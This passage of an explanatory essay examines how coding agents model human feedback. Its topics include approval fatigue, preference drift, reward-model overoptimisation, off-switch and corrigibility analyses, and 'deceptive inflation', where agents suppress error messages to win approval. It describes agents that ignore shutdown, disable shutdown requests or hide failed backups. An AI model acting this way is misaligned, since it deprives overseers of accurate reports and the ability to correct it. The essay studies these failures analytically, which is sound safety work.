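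Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers. The testers also weren't risking their own code. Anthropic published the study to support replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, fatigue is the obvious explanation for at least part of such a large drop.

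Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at changes over months. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share rises to over 40%. Interruptions also rise, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and intervene when needed.

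A larger share of auto-approved sessions would change the overall profile even if users behaved as before within each mode. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns when approving manually and 21% when the agent runs on its own, and that sessions in both modes are equally long. Raising the share of auto-approved sessions from 20% to 40% then raises interruptions from 5% to 9% of all turns. If the agent kept a separate profile for each mode, like the delivery robot with its levels of autonomy, neither profile would change.

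The rise in auto-approval might not reflect changing users either. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. If heavy users always auto-approve 45% of their sessions and light users always auto-approve 15%, the average can rise without anyone changing. With one heavy user in every six new users, newcomers would average 20%. If only heavy users reach 750 sessions, the average at that point would be 45%. Anthropic also points out that some users may simply have discovered the setting, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

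More interruptions don't necessarily mean more disapproval. Claude classified a sample of interruptions and attributed 32% to missing technical context or corrections, 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% to users who already had enough help to continue alone. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

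A coding agent could use averages like these as a sensible prior for a new user, but it can learn little from them about any one person's judgement. A refusal rate of 3% could mean that every user refuses 3% of prompts, or that nine users in ten refuse nothing and the tenth refuses 30%. The agent can learn how often its own user refuses only from its record of her decisions, which may be out of date.

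### How much to remember

An agent can allow for change by giving old responses less weight, as constant-step updating does. The simplest version to analyse averages only the last n responses. A small n makes the estimate noisy, while a large n makes it slow to reflect changes in the person's feedback.

Suppose a user's approval rate rises steadily from 60% to 80% over 1,000 prompts, or by d = 0.0002 per prompt. At the end of that period, windows of different lengths have these errors, in percentage points:

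| Responses in the window | Random error | Lag | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.0 | 0.2 | 9.0 |
| 200 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 10.1 |

The squared error is roughly p(1 − p)/n + (dn/2)², which is smallest when

n = (2p(1 − p)/d²)^(1/3).

With p = 0.8, this gives a window of 200 responses. If the drift were eight times as fast, the best window would shrink to 50 and its error would double to about 7 points. While the drift lasts, collecting more data doesn't help, because a longer window would increase the lag. The agent won't know d in advance, but it can run several windows side by side and use whichever has best predicted the user's next response.

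Sudden changes cause more error when the agent has a long memory. If a user who has approved 90% of 1,000 edits begins approving only 30%, an estimate based on a simple count takes another 1,000 responses to fall to 60%. An estimate updated with a constant step of 0.1 reaches 60% in about seven. The agent could also keep its long memory but test for sudden changes. A user with a 90% approval rate has only about a 7 in a million chance of refusing at least ten of the next twenty edits, so if that happens, the agent can discard the old counts. If the agent runs this test after every response, the overall chance of a false alarm will be higher.

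An agent that quickly forgets old feedback handles fatigue poorly. It would learn from a tired user that she approves nearly everything, and would still predict that the next morning, after she has rested. It would do better to include the number of prompts so far that day in its description of the situation. Similarly, if a developer changes the default from approval prompts to automatic checks, as Anthropic did in August 2026, the date of the change is known, and the agent can start a new count from then.

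### Preference switches the agent can't see

A test for sudden change works only if the new preference shows up in the data. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that keep notes on each user's preferences. They can learn by asking questions before they act and from the user's corrections afterwards.

A user might at first want finished work committed straight to the main branch of her code, but later want a colleague to review it first. An agent that asks only when it is unsure will find a clear note of her old preference in its memory and commit the work without asking. If it also ignores what she says afterwards, its record will not show that she changed her mind.

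Liang and colleagues state a proposition about a user whose preferences switch at most K times in T rounds. If the agent's notes always seem to make the user's preference clear and it never uses feedback after acting, its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to T. If it updates its notes after the first mistake following each switch, the expected number is at most of order K, regardless of T.

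The first half assumes that the agent asks only when its notes leave it unsure. An agent that repeated an old question every 50 tasks would discover a switch within 50 tasks, without any corrections. The second half assumes that the user corrects every mistake and that her correction reveals what she wants. If she corrects only 30% of mistakes, the agent makes 3.3 mistakes on average before its first correction.

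They also tested four agents on household-robot and shopping tasks, using simulated users. The agents learned one set of preferences and took a test, then had a chance to learn a changed set and took a second test. The table shows the share of test tasks the agents got right.

| Agent | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
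| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Learns from corrections after acting | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the agent that only asked beforehand did worse than the agent without a memory, so outdated notes were worse than none. In the shopping tasks, that agent improved after the change, so it wasn't always stuck with its old notes, but it remained well behind the agents that learned from corrections.

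Users of coding agents often stop giving some of their feedback. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. These users can still interrupt the agent, but they no longer see the prompts where they might have refused an action.

### Later training that erases earlier feedback

What an agent has learned can also wear away when somebody, or something, else starts supplying the feedback. Developers may train an agent further with an automated scorer that checks only whether it completed the task. Brennan and colleagues calculate what this does to their counting learner in a situation where humans rewarded following a rule h times and never rewarded breaking it to complete the task. After n more rounds in which the scorer always rewards the task, the learner breaks the rule with probability

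(α + n) / (α + β + h + n).

With equal pseudo-counts α and β, this probability reaches one half when n = h, so reversing what humans taught takes as many rounds with the scorer as the humans took to teach it.

The first violation comes much sooner. For large h, it becomes more likely than not after about √(2h ln 2) rounds. With one pseudo-count for each action, that is 12 rounds if the agent has had 100 rounds of human feedback, and 37 if it has had 1,000. If 100 copies of the agent are running, the first violation is likely after only about four rounds, even with 1,000 rounds of human feedback. A learner with a constant step of 0.1 is even more fragile, because the scorer can reverse its behaviour within seven rounds, however long the human training lasted.

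Only some strong priors help. With 10,000 pseudo-counts against the task and 100 rounds of human feedback, reversal takes about 10,100 rounds, and the first violation takes about 119. The prior that gives 99% probability to "humans never reward the task" adds no protection, because the scorer's first reward rules that hypothesis out.

A feedback model can avoid this erosion by recording the source of each response and leaving the scorer's verdicts out of the user's counts. Keeping the two sources separate is harder for a neural network that learns from both with the same weights.

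### When the true profile depends on the agent

Excluding the scorer's verdicts protects the estimate of the user's profile, but the profile itself may depend on the agent. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes human feedback as the clearest example of "interaction-driven non-stationarity", meaning change caused by the interaction itself. The agent changes its behaviour as it learns the profile, and this new behaviour changes the profile.

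Machine-learning researchers study such loops under the name performative prediction. A traffic forecast is a familiar case, since drivers who hear of a jam take another road. For the coding agent, let F(q) be the share of edits the user approves when the agent acts on a forecast of q. A forecast is a fixed point if acting on it makes it true:

q = F(q).

Suppose the agent checks its work less carefully when it expects approval, so that a forecast of q leads to an actual approval rate of F(q) = 0.9 − 0.5q. If it first forecasts 90%, the user approves only 45% of its work. If it then forecasts 45%, it takes more care and she approves 67.5%. Using each new rate as the next forecast gives 56%, then 62%. The forecasts approach the fixed point, 60%, and each round halves the remaining error.

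They converge because the approval rate changes by less than the forecast does. If the slope of F were −1.2 instead of −0.5, every correction would overshoot by more than the error it was correcting, and the error would grow by 20% a round. Smaller updates would solve that problem. If the agent moved its forecast only a tenth of the way toward the observed approval rate, the error would shrink by 22% a round.

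There may also be several fixed points. Suppose the agent stops pointing out the risks of its edits when it forecasts approval above 80%, and the user then approves 95% of them. At lower forecasts it lists every risk, and she approves 60%. An agent that starts with an estimate of 90% will end up at 95%, while one that starts at 50% will end up at 60%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated for the same user and the same edits, and more data of the same kind will only confirm the one the agent has reached.

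So "her approval rate for these edits" depends on how the agent behaves, and the profile has to include the agent's policy: P(response | situation, action, person, policy). Each fixed point shows the profile under one policy. To learn how she responds under others, the agent has to vary its own behaviour, for example by listing the risks of some randomly chosen edits regardless of its forecast. It can't try every policy, but it may only need to vary the few habits she responds to.

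Forecast accuracy doesn't favour the better fixed point either. The average logarithmic penalty of a correct forecast is 0.20 nats when the user approves 95% of edits and 0.67 nats when she approves 60%. An agent that chose its behaviour to make its forecasts more accurate would therefore stop telling her about the risks.

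## How accurate must the model be before the agent acts on it?

Accurate forecasts are useful only if they improve the agent's decisions, and some decisions don't need much accuracy. Suppose the coding agent can fix a bug in two ways, and the user would approve the first 70% of the time and the second 60%. If each estimate is off by less than 5 points, the first estimate stays above 65% and the second stays below it, so the agent ranks the fixes correctly. In general, errors smaller than half the gap between two actions' approval rates can't reverse their order. Even if larger errors do reverse it, the action with the highest estimate is at most 2e worse than the best one when every estimate is within e of the truth.

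Ranking the fixes also takes less data than estimating their rates precisely. To estimate one of these rates to within 5 points with 95% confidence, the agent needs 320 to 370 responses. To have a 95% chance of ranking the two fixes correctly, it needs only about 120 responses to each. With 20 responses to each, it would pick the wrong fix about a quarter of the time.

Other decisions depend on whether a forecast is above or below a threshold, as in Flip-Team's rule for handing over control. Suppose a question takes the user one minute and undoing an unwanted edit takes her 20. Acting without asking then saves her time on average if her approval rate is above 95%. A forecast of 99% can be 3 points too high without changing that decision, but if a forecast of 96% is 3 points too high, the agent will act when it should have asked. If she would lose a week, or about 10,000 minutes, to an unwanted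 action, the threshold rises to 99.99%. By the 3/n rule, the agent would need about 30,000 approvals without a refusal to be confident that her approval rate is that high, so in practice it should always ask before such an action.

### Choosing among many estimates

The margin argument needs every estimate to be accurate, which is harder to ensure when there are many of them. As in the earlier example of 100 edits, the edit that looks best has probably been lucky. Suppose the user would approve each of 50 possible edits 60% of the time, and the agent has tried each one 20 times. The highest observed approval rate is most often 85% (17 approvals), and on average it is 83%.

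Here the overestimate does no harm by itself, because all 50 edits are equally good. It does harm if the agent skips the approval prompt because of that 85% estimate, or if a better edit with a longer record is competing. For example, if a 51st edit has a true approval rate of 75% and a record of 375 approvals in 500 tries, there is a 93% chance that at least one of the other 50 looks better. The agent will then usually choose an edit the user approves 60% of the time over one she approves 75% of the time, only because it has less data on the worse edit.

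Keeping all 50 estimates within 5 points takes only about 1,040 responses per edit, compared with 370 when just one edit's estimate must be that accurate. If the errors are normally distributed with standard error s, the expected overestimate for the highest-rated of M equally good options is at most s√(2 ln M), which grows slowly with M. But M can be very large, because a coding agent can generate thousands of candidate edits in the time it takes the user to judge one.

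A learner with a correct prior can allow for this. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for the case where the true values and the errors are independent and normally distributed. If the errors average zero, the expected true value of an option with estimate x is

mean + (x − mean) × Var(true values) / (Var(true values) + Var(errors)).

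If true approval rates have a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 points, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 11 points, an edit with an estimated approval rate of 85% has an expected true rate of 71%. A Beta prior with a mean of 60% and 23 pseudo-counts makes almost the same correction.

### Over-optimised reward models

Gao et al. found that searching harder can leave the user worse off. The formula above rules this out, because under it a higher estimate always means a higher expected true value, even if the true value falls short of the estimate. They used one reward model, the "gold" model, as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller "proxy" models on its choices. They then optimised a language model against the proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. As optimisation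 continued, the gold score first rose and then fell.

For the best of n responses, the gold score followed

d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and original language models, and α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/2β. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must violate the assumptions of the simple formula or that something besides noise is at work.

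Rare but large errors are enough to cause a decline. Suppose that for one candidate edit in a thousand, the feedback model gives its highest forecast even though the user would almost certainly reject the edit. An agent that chooses the candidate with the highest forecast would propose such an edit 1% of the time when it has 10 candidates and 63% of the time when it has 1,000.

Newer work asks how much feedback a given amount of optimisation needs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that when rewards are independent and normally distributed, the achievable improvement grows roughly like

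√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted KL divergence from the original model. Once K passes about log M, further optimisation gains nothing and risks exploiting errors. For an agent that picks the best of N candidates, K is roughly log N − 1, so N should grow no faster than the number of comparisons.

They tested how the best gold score depends on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, while a formula linear in M explained 57%. Log M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. If the gain is proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases it by only 40%. As in the 2022 experiments, no people supplied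 the labels.

Retraining the model on fresh feedback helps, since people can reject the responses that exploited the old model. But the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining only slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

### Acting on the lower end of the range

An agent can also rank actions by the lower end of a confidence interval instead of by the estimate. The edit with 375 approvals in 500 tries has a 95% lower bound of 71%. The lower bound is 64% for an edit with 17 approvals in 20 tries and 70% for one with 18. The agent therefore picks one of the 50 less-tested edits only if it has at least 19 approvals, which reduces the chance of the bad swap from 93% to under 3%.

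If each action's interval contains its true rate, the loss from this rule is at most the width of the best action's interval. The agent therefore needs good data on one good action, but not on the others. This is why lowering the estimates for poorly covered actions worked in the four-action example by Zhu and colleagues.

The rule is the opposite of UCB, which favours actions the agent knows little about, and used alone it would keep the agent from ever trying those actions. A coding agent could use the upper bound to choose what to ask about and the lower bound to choose what to do without asking. Neither bound corrects for bias, though. If the agent can't see the release calendar, more data will narrow its interval around the wrong rate.

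Caution can also respond to results. In Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the agent scores each action by its usefulness minus λ times a penalty. The penalty measures how far a group of overseers' scores for the action differ from their scores for a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. A feedback model could be one of the overseers. After each action, λ changes by

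η × (loss − α),

where the loss is between 0 and 1, α is the target average loss and η is a step size. With a target of 5%, one failure raises λ as much as 19 safe actions lower it. The long-run average loss is guaranteed not to exceed the target, even if the overseers are unreliable or the situations change, and the rates in their experiments closely matched the targets.

The guarantee requires a safe fallback and a loss the agent can observe. If the user notices only 30% of bad edits, a recorded failure rate of 5% means a true rate of about 17%. An average can also be low despite a rare disaster, such as a deleted database.

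### From a wrong model of the person to a wrong reward

A feedback model predicts a person's responses without explaining them. To infer the reward behind them, the agent also needs a human model, an assumption about how someone with a given reward behaves. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan studied how errors in that assumption affect the inferred reward in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). The researchers used agents that learn from demonstrations by maximum likelihood, and measured the human model's error as the KL divergence between the person's actual choices and the predicted ones.

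In the worst case, a tiny error in the human model makes the inferred reward badly wrong. Hong and co-authors prove that when actions are continuous, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the model while the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half its largest possible value.

Hong and colleagues give an example with one recorded action on a scale from 0 to 1. The person behaves as the model predicts unless her reward parameter is below 0.001. Below that, she is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an action in a narrow band around the recorded one. If the band is a trillionth of the scale wide, even then she chooses an action in it only about 0.1% of the time, and the KL divergence is roughly 0.02 nats. But an action in that band is overwhelming evidence that her parameter is below 0.001, and the agent interprets it as an ordinary choice. Hong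 and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice because the deviation from the model has to be exactly where the data happen to be.

They also prove a more hopeful result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence.

The constant c measures how sharply the log-probability of the person's choices curves as the reward parameters change. It must be positive, which roughly means that if an action becomes less attractive as a parameter increases, it can't become more attractive as the parameter increases further. Because the theorem bounds the squared error, halving the bound on the error requires reducing the KL divergence to a quarter. The theorem also assumes that the reward is identifiable, so it doesn't help with the careful and careless users who produce the same record.

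A further result bounds the KL divergence when the person misjudges what actions lead to, but the bound can be too loose to be useful. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.01 in her beliefs about the transitions gives a bound of 1,000 nats.

The experiments are better evidence that small errors usually have small effects. In simulated navigation tasks, the reward error shrank as the human model improved, whether the simulated person was short-sighted or overestimated her control. Ten people also played a spacecraft-landing game and often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, then moved the human model in steps from near-perfect play towards that policy. The estimate of where the players were trying to land improved throughout. But a developer who doesn't know a person's true policy can't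 move the model straight towards it.

*Human irrationality* (2021) compares learners that know how a simulated person is irrational with learners that assume she is merely noisy. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrationality itself. If a short-sighted person heads for a small reward because she can't see a larger one, a learner that assumes she is merely noisy concludes that she prefers the small one.

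### Should the agent let the user stop it?

An agent that considers ignoring an override needs a model of the human, because it has to judge whether the human is right. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple version of this decision. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a human to permit it or switch the robot off. Both aim for the outcome that is best for the human, but only the human knows how good the plan is.

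Suppose an edit has a 75% chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 25% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 7.5 − 5 = 2.5 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Waiting for the user's decision is worth 7.5 on average if she permits every good edit and blocks every bad one. Hadfield-Menell et al. prove that waiting for a perfectly rational human is never worse than acting at once or doing nothing, and is strictly better if the plan could be either good or bad.

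The agent gains from waiting only because her response depends on the edit's value. If it treated an override as a random event, like a power cut, and expected permission 70% of the time regardless of the edit's quality, it would value waiting at 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75, less than the 2.5 it expects from acting. A perfectly accurate feedback profile therefore gives the agent a reason to defer only if the agent also treats her responses as evidence about what is good for her.

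Human error weakens the case for waiting. If the agent is 75% sure that the edit is good and the user makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 7.5 − 12.5e, which is better than acting as long as e is below 40%. If the agent is 98% sure, it should wait only if e is below about 4%. So if an overconfident agent is 98% sure when it should be 75% sure, and the user errs 10% of the time, it will act without waiting and get 2.5 on average instead of 6.25.

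For a robot whose belief about the plan's value is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting is

σ² × s − |μ| × q.

Here s is the average rate at which the chance of permission rises with the plan's value, and q is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. A driverless car taking a toddler to nursery should give little weight to the toddler's wish to stop, because the car is fairly sure what to do (σ is small) and the toddler's choices hardly depend on whether it is driving well (s is small).

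If the agent doesn't know how often the user errs, it may be unable to tell from the approval rate whether to act or wait. Two users from an earlier example both approve 70% of edits, but on reflection the careless one (C = 0.7) would approve them all and the careful one (C = 0.9) only 75%. With the values above, and assuming that their considered judgements are right, the agent should act for the careless user, because acting is worth 10 and waiting 7. It should wait for the careful user, because acting is worth 2.5 and waiting 6.25.

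### More realistic versions of the game

Deferring can lead to worse outcomes even when the human makes no mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has a script for deleting files. The user knows whether her operating system is version 1 or 2, and the assistant knows which version the script was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

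| User's system | Value of running a version 1 script | Value of running a version 2 script |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to permit the script only on version 2, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs version 1 scripts without asking and waits on the rest, the average is 1.75. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information can make the best assistant defer less. But if the assistant can tell the human everything it knows, the human can safely make every decision. A coding agent could often do this by stating in the prompt which version the script supports.

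*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* relaxes other assumptions. If the game lasts 100 rounds and the user says "shut down" in the first, the robot learns that its first plan was bad, but it may prefer to pause and propose another instead of shutting down. Adding a "wait" response removes this problem, because the user can then save "shut down" for when she means it. If each question takes up her time, the robot will sometimes act without asking. This failure is milder than open defiance, because in most of these cases the robot still doesn't carry out the plan she rejected.

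### When disobedience pays, and when it only seems to

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers the human's preferences from her orders and does what it thinks she would like best. If the second robot's model is correct and the human sometimes errs, the second robot does better on average. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

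This advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something she cares about. If a coding agent represents edits only by speed and test results, it will never follow a request for a slower edit that is easier to read, because no weighting of speed and tests makes that edit the best choice. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features made robots more obedient and did no lasting harm. Getting the human's noise level wrong didn't matter for a robot using maximum likelihood, because the error rescaled all the estimates without changing their order.

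One proposed check is for the robot to obey the first ten orders, say, and work out for each whether it would have followed that order if it had been the only evidence. A robot using maximum likelihood should almost always find that it would have. If it often finds that it wouldn't have, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how an error can completely remove the agent's incentive to defer. In his example, a risky action is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, only the human knows which, and a safe action is always worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the agent value the risky action at 2 or 54 instead. The agent then takes the risky action whatever the human orders, because both values are higher than the safe action's 1. In 5% of all cases, the error occurs when the risky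 action is really worth −50. This produces an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the best possible gain of 2. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty agent rules out the possibility that shutting down is better.

If the designers hard-code the agent to obey the shutdown instruction, the human can order the safe action and shut the agent down if it disobeys, which gives an average value of 0.9. But a faulty agent will avoid the situations where the instruction works if it can. Rewarding shutdown makes even a sound agent seek it, and compensating the agent for what it loses by shutting down still fails if the agent benefits slightly from avoiding the button.

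The check by Milli and colleagues can miss errors too. In another of Carey's examples, an agent can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. It predicts the human's orders perfectly, passes the check, and then always performs the bad version. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify, not on the whole model being right.

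Clark (2026) argues more generally in *The Veto Variable* that an agent that is certain of its goal and its own competence sees a possible override only as a loss, even if the goal is benevolent. Clark accepts that well-calibrated uncertainty and a rational human can reverse this, but a flawed model may not meet those conditions.

### Designs that allow for error

AI safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it and shut it down. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) tries to keep an agent corrigible despite errors by giving deference its own reward. The agent gets five rewards, for waiting for permission, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that the task reward can't outweigh the safety rewards.

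For a single decision, the probability that the agent acts without permission, switches itself off, lies or has an irreversible effect is at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (ε_control + 4ε_model).

The three Δs are safety margins that follow from the weights, ε_control is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one, and ε_model is the largest error in its learned total score. By the same margin argument as before, if each margin is at least 1 and the policy is optimal, a model error of at most 1/1,200 keeps the probability below 1%. Multiplying all the weights by ten wouldn't help, because it would multiply the errors in the total as well.

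The theorem limits the largest error over every possible history, which is a much stronger requirement than limiting the mean-squared error, as the abstract describes it. A learned score for deference could be accurate on average but badly wrong in one situation, and an agent that searches for high scores would tend to find that situation. The guarantee that the human benefits also assumes that she switches the agent off whenever she should expect its action to do harm. In Anthropic's test, 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command, and an agent that waits for permission before every action would give people many more prompts to click through.

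Nayebi's extension to many steps has a more serious limitation. It requires every margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible score for one step, where γ is the discount factor. Since the weights must also be in decreasing order, this is possible only if γ is below 1/9, so the agent must value a reward one step ahead at less than a ninth of the same reward now. According to the paper, the multi-step guarantee of human benefit is also informative only if the average task value at every safe step is at least the maximum for a single step.

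*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) avoids the need for a model of the person. The agent is given the option of refusing corrections without penalty. Its reward for an action is its forecast of how well that action would turn out if it refused all corrections, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The forecast is the same whether the agent accepts or refuses, so forecast errors don't affect that choice, and the bonus makes accepting the better option. This works for almost any goal, including a mistaken one, where the off-switch argument fails.

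The agent still uses its forecasts to choose among actions, and some actions may stop corrections from arriving. In Hudson's example, a robot can walk straight to its target or make a detour to press a button that disables shutdown requests. The robot can refuse requests without penalty, so the detour only wastes time, and a robot with accurate forecasts walks straight to the target. But if the detour loses the robot one point and its forecasts can each be off by more than half a point, it may press the button anyway.

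## Does an accurate model of feedback capture what the person wants?

Suppose the coding agent's feedback model gives the user's true response probabilities for every edit, with no label noise, drift or gaps in the data. The agent can still be badly wrong about what she wants, because she responds to what she sees and believes about the edit, which may differ from what it does.

Suppose the agent can write a nightly backup script in two ways, both of which fail 25% of the time. One script prints an error when it fails, and the user then runs the backup by hand. The other suppresses its errors, so its log is always clean. The user approves 90% of runs with a clean log and 10% of runs with an error. Her approval rate is therefore 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70% for the script that reports errors and 90% for the silent one. But she wants working backups, and the silent script leaves her without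 a backup on 25% of nights.

After five responses to each script, there is a 66% chance that the silent one has more approvals. The chance rises to 93% after 20 responses and to over 99.9% after 100, so more data makes the agent more certain of the wrong answer. Asking her again, or asking colleagues who read the same log, doesn't help.

### What partial observation rewards

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons and train an agent to maximise it. In their model, the evaluator sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer the option with the higher expected value under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, the learned reward converges to this expected value, up to a constant.

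In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics software, which works half the time, and can keep error messages out of the log. Success is worth 10, skipping the installation 0, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −6 because it is harder to diagnose. Attempting the installation is therefore worth 2.5 on average if the agent leaves errors visible and 2 if it hides them. When the log doesn't mention the installation, the evaluator assigns probability p to a hidden failure and 1 − p to a skipped installation, so the outcome looks worth −6p to her. Attempting the installation with errors hidden then looks worth 5 − 3p on average, which is more than 2.5 when p is below 5/6, so the agent keeps hiding failures unless she is about 83% sure that an empty log means a hidden failure.

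Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent's policy looks better to the evaluator than the best policy does, and it makes her overestimate its results more.

Suspicious evaluators cause a different problem. Suppose another installer prints nothing when it succeeds, unless the agent asks for a detailed log. Success is worth 10, or 8 if the evaluator has to read the long log. The installer works 80% of the time, and a visible failure is worth −5. The quiet installation is best, with an average value of 7, against 5.4 for the detailed log and 0 for skipping the installation. But skipping also leaves the log empty. If the evaluator believes with probability p that an empty log means success, skipping looks worth 10p and the quiet installation only 8p − 1, so the quiet installation never looks best. The agent learns to produce the long log if p is below 0.54 and to skip the installation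 if p is higher. Lang and colleagues call the first outcome overjustification, in which an agent gives up real value to stop the evaluator from underestimating how well it did.

The paper proves that if the policy RLHF favours isn't truly the best, and the best policy isn't one that RLHF favours, the favoured policy must show at least one of two faults: it causes more overestimation than the best policy, or less underestimation. This follows because a policy's apparent value minus its true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, and the favoured policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. It also applies to DPO.

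The gap between apparent and true value closes if the evaluator reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the agent behaves. But such an evaluator could work out the agent's average performance without looking at any logs.

### Correcting for what the person believes

If the agent knows what the user believes when she sees a log, it can treat her approval as a judgement of what she believes happened. Lang and colleagues tested this in four toy cases with a simulated human whose beliefs the learner knew. Ordinary RLHF produced a bad policy in all four, while the corrected version produced the best one in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback was consistent with more than one answer.

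The failure came from the graphics software example, where a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The agent can learn only the average value of the two cases from feedback, so it can overvalue success with suppressed errors and keep suppressing them. Without this ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

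*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces beliefs about whole sequences of events with beliefs about a few features. One of its examples is about code review. The table shows how strongly the user believes each feature is present in five blocks of code, with scores added for illustration.

| Block | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Her score |
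|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −5 |

Each score is the sum of the features, weighted by how much she values them. Blocks A to D show that her weights are 5 for validity, 2 for simplicity and −4 for a syntax error. These blocks give no information about vulnerabilities, so a learner with only this data could conclude that she likes vulnerabilities.

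Block D contains a vulnerability that she missed. A learner that assumed she had seen it would infer from blocks A through D that vulnerabilities don't bother her, since she gave D exactly the score that validity alone is worth. Block E, where she does notice a vulnerability, shows that one is worth −10 to her. A learner that accounts for what she overlooked can then calculate that D is worth −5 to her, although she gave it 5.

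In general, a learner can recover the user's values if the true features of every possible outcome are a weighted sum of the feature combinations she believed she saw. Prior knowledge, such as knowing that two weights are equal and opposite, can sometimes supply information missing from the feedback. The learner must also know which features matter and what she noticed in each case. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by allowing a broader model, as long as it can represent her true values and feedback. If only one set of values fits the feedback under the broader model, it is the right one, but a broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI systems, but have not tested this.

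The backup scripts show how hard the condition can be to meet. The user's refusals may mean that she dislikes failed backups or only that she dislikes error messages, because she sees an error message whenever she sees evidence of a failure. To tell which, the agent needs her response to a case where one occurs without the other, such as a harmless warning from a successful run.

### Beliefs about the agent

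A person's opinion of the agent also affects her feedback. A user might reject a fast refactoring that she would accept from a colleague, because she doubts that the agent can finish it safely.

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025), participants compared 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each pair showed one faster drive and one more cautious drive, both legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015).

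The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the one that had watched nothing. The researchers analysed only 138 of 259 participants, excluding most of the others for failing attention checks, and used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. The study is decent evidence that beliefs about an agent can change preferences, but weak evidence of how much they do so in ordinary use.

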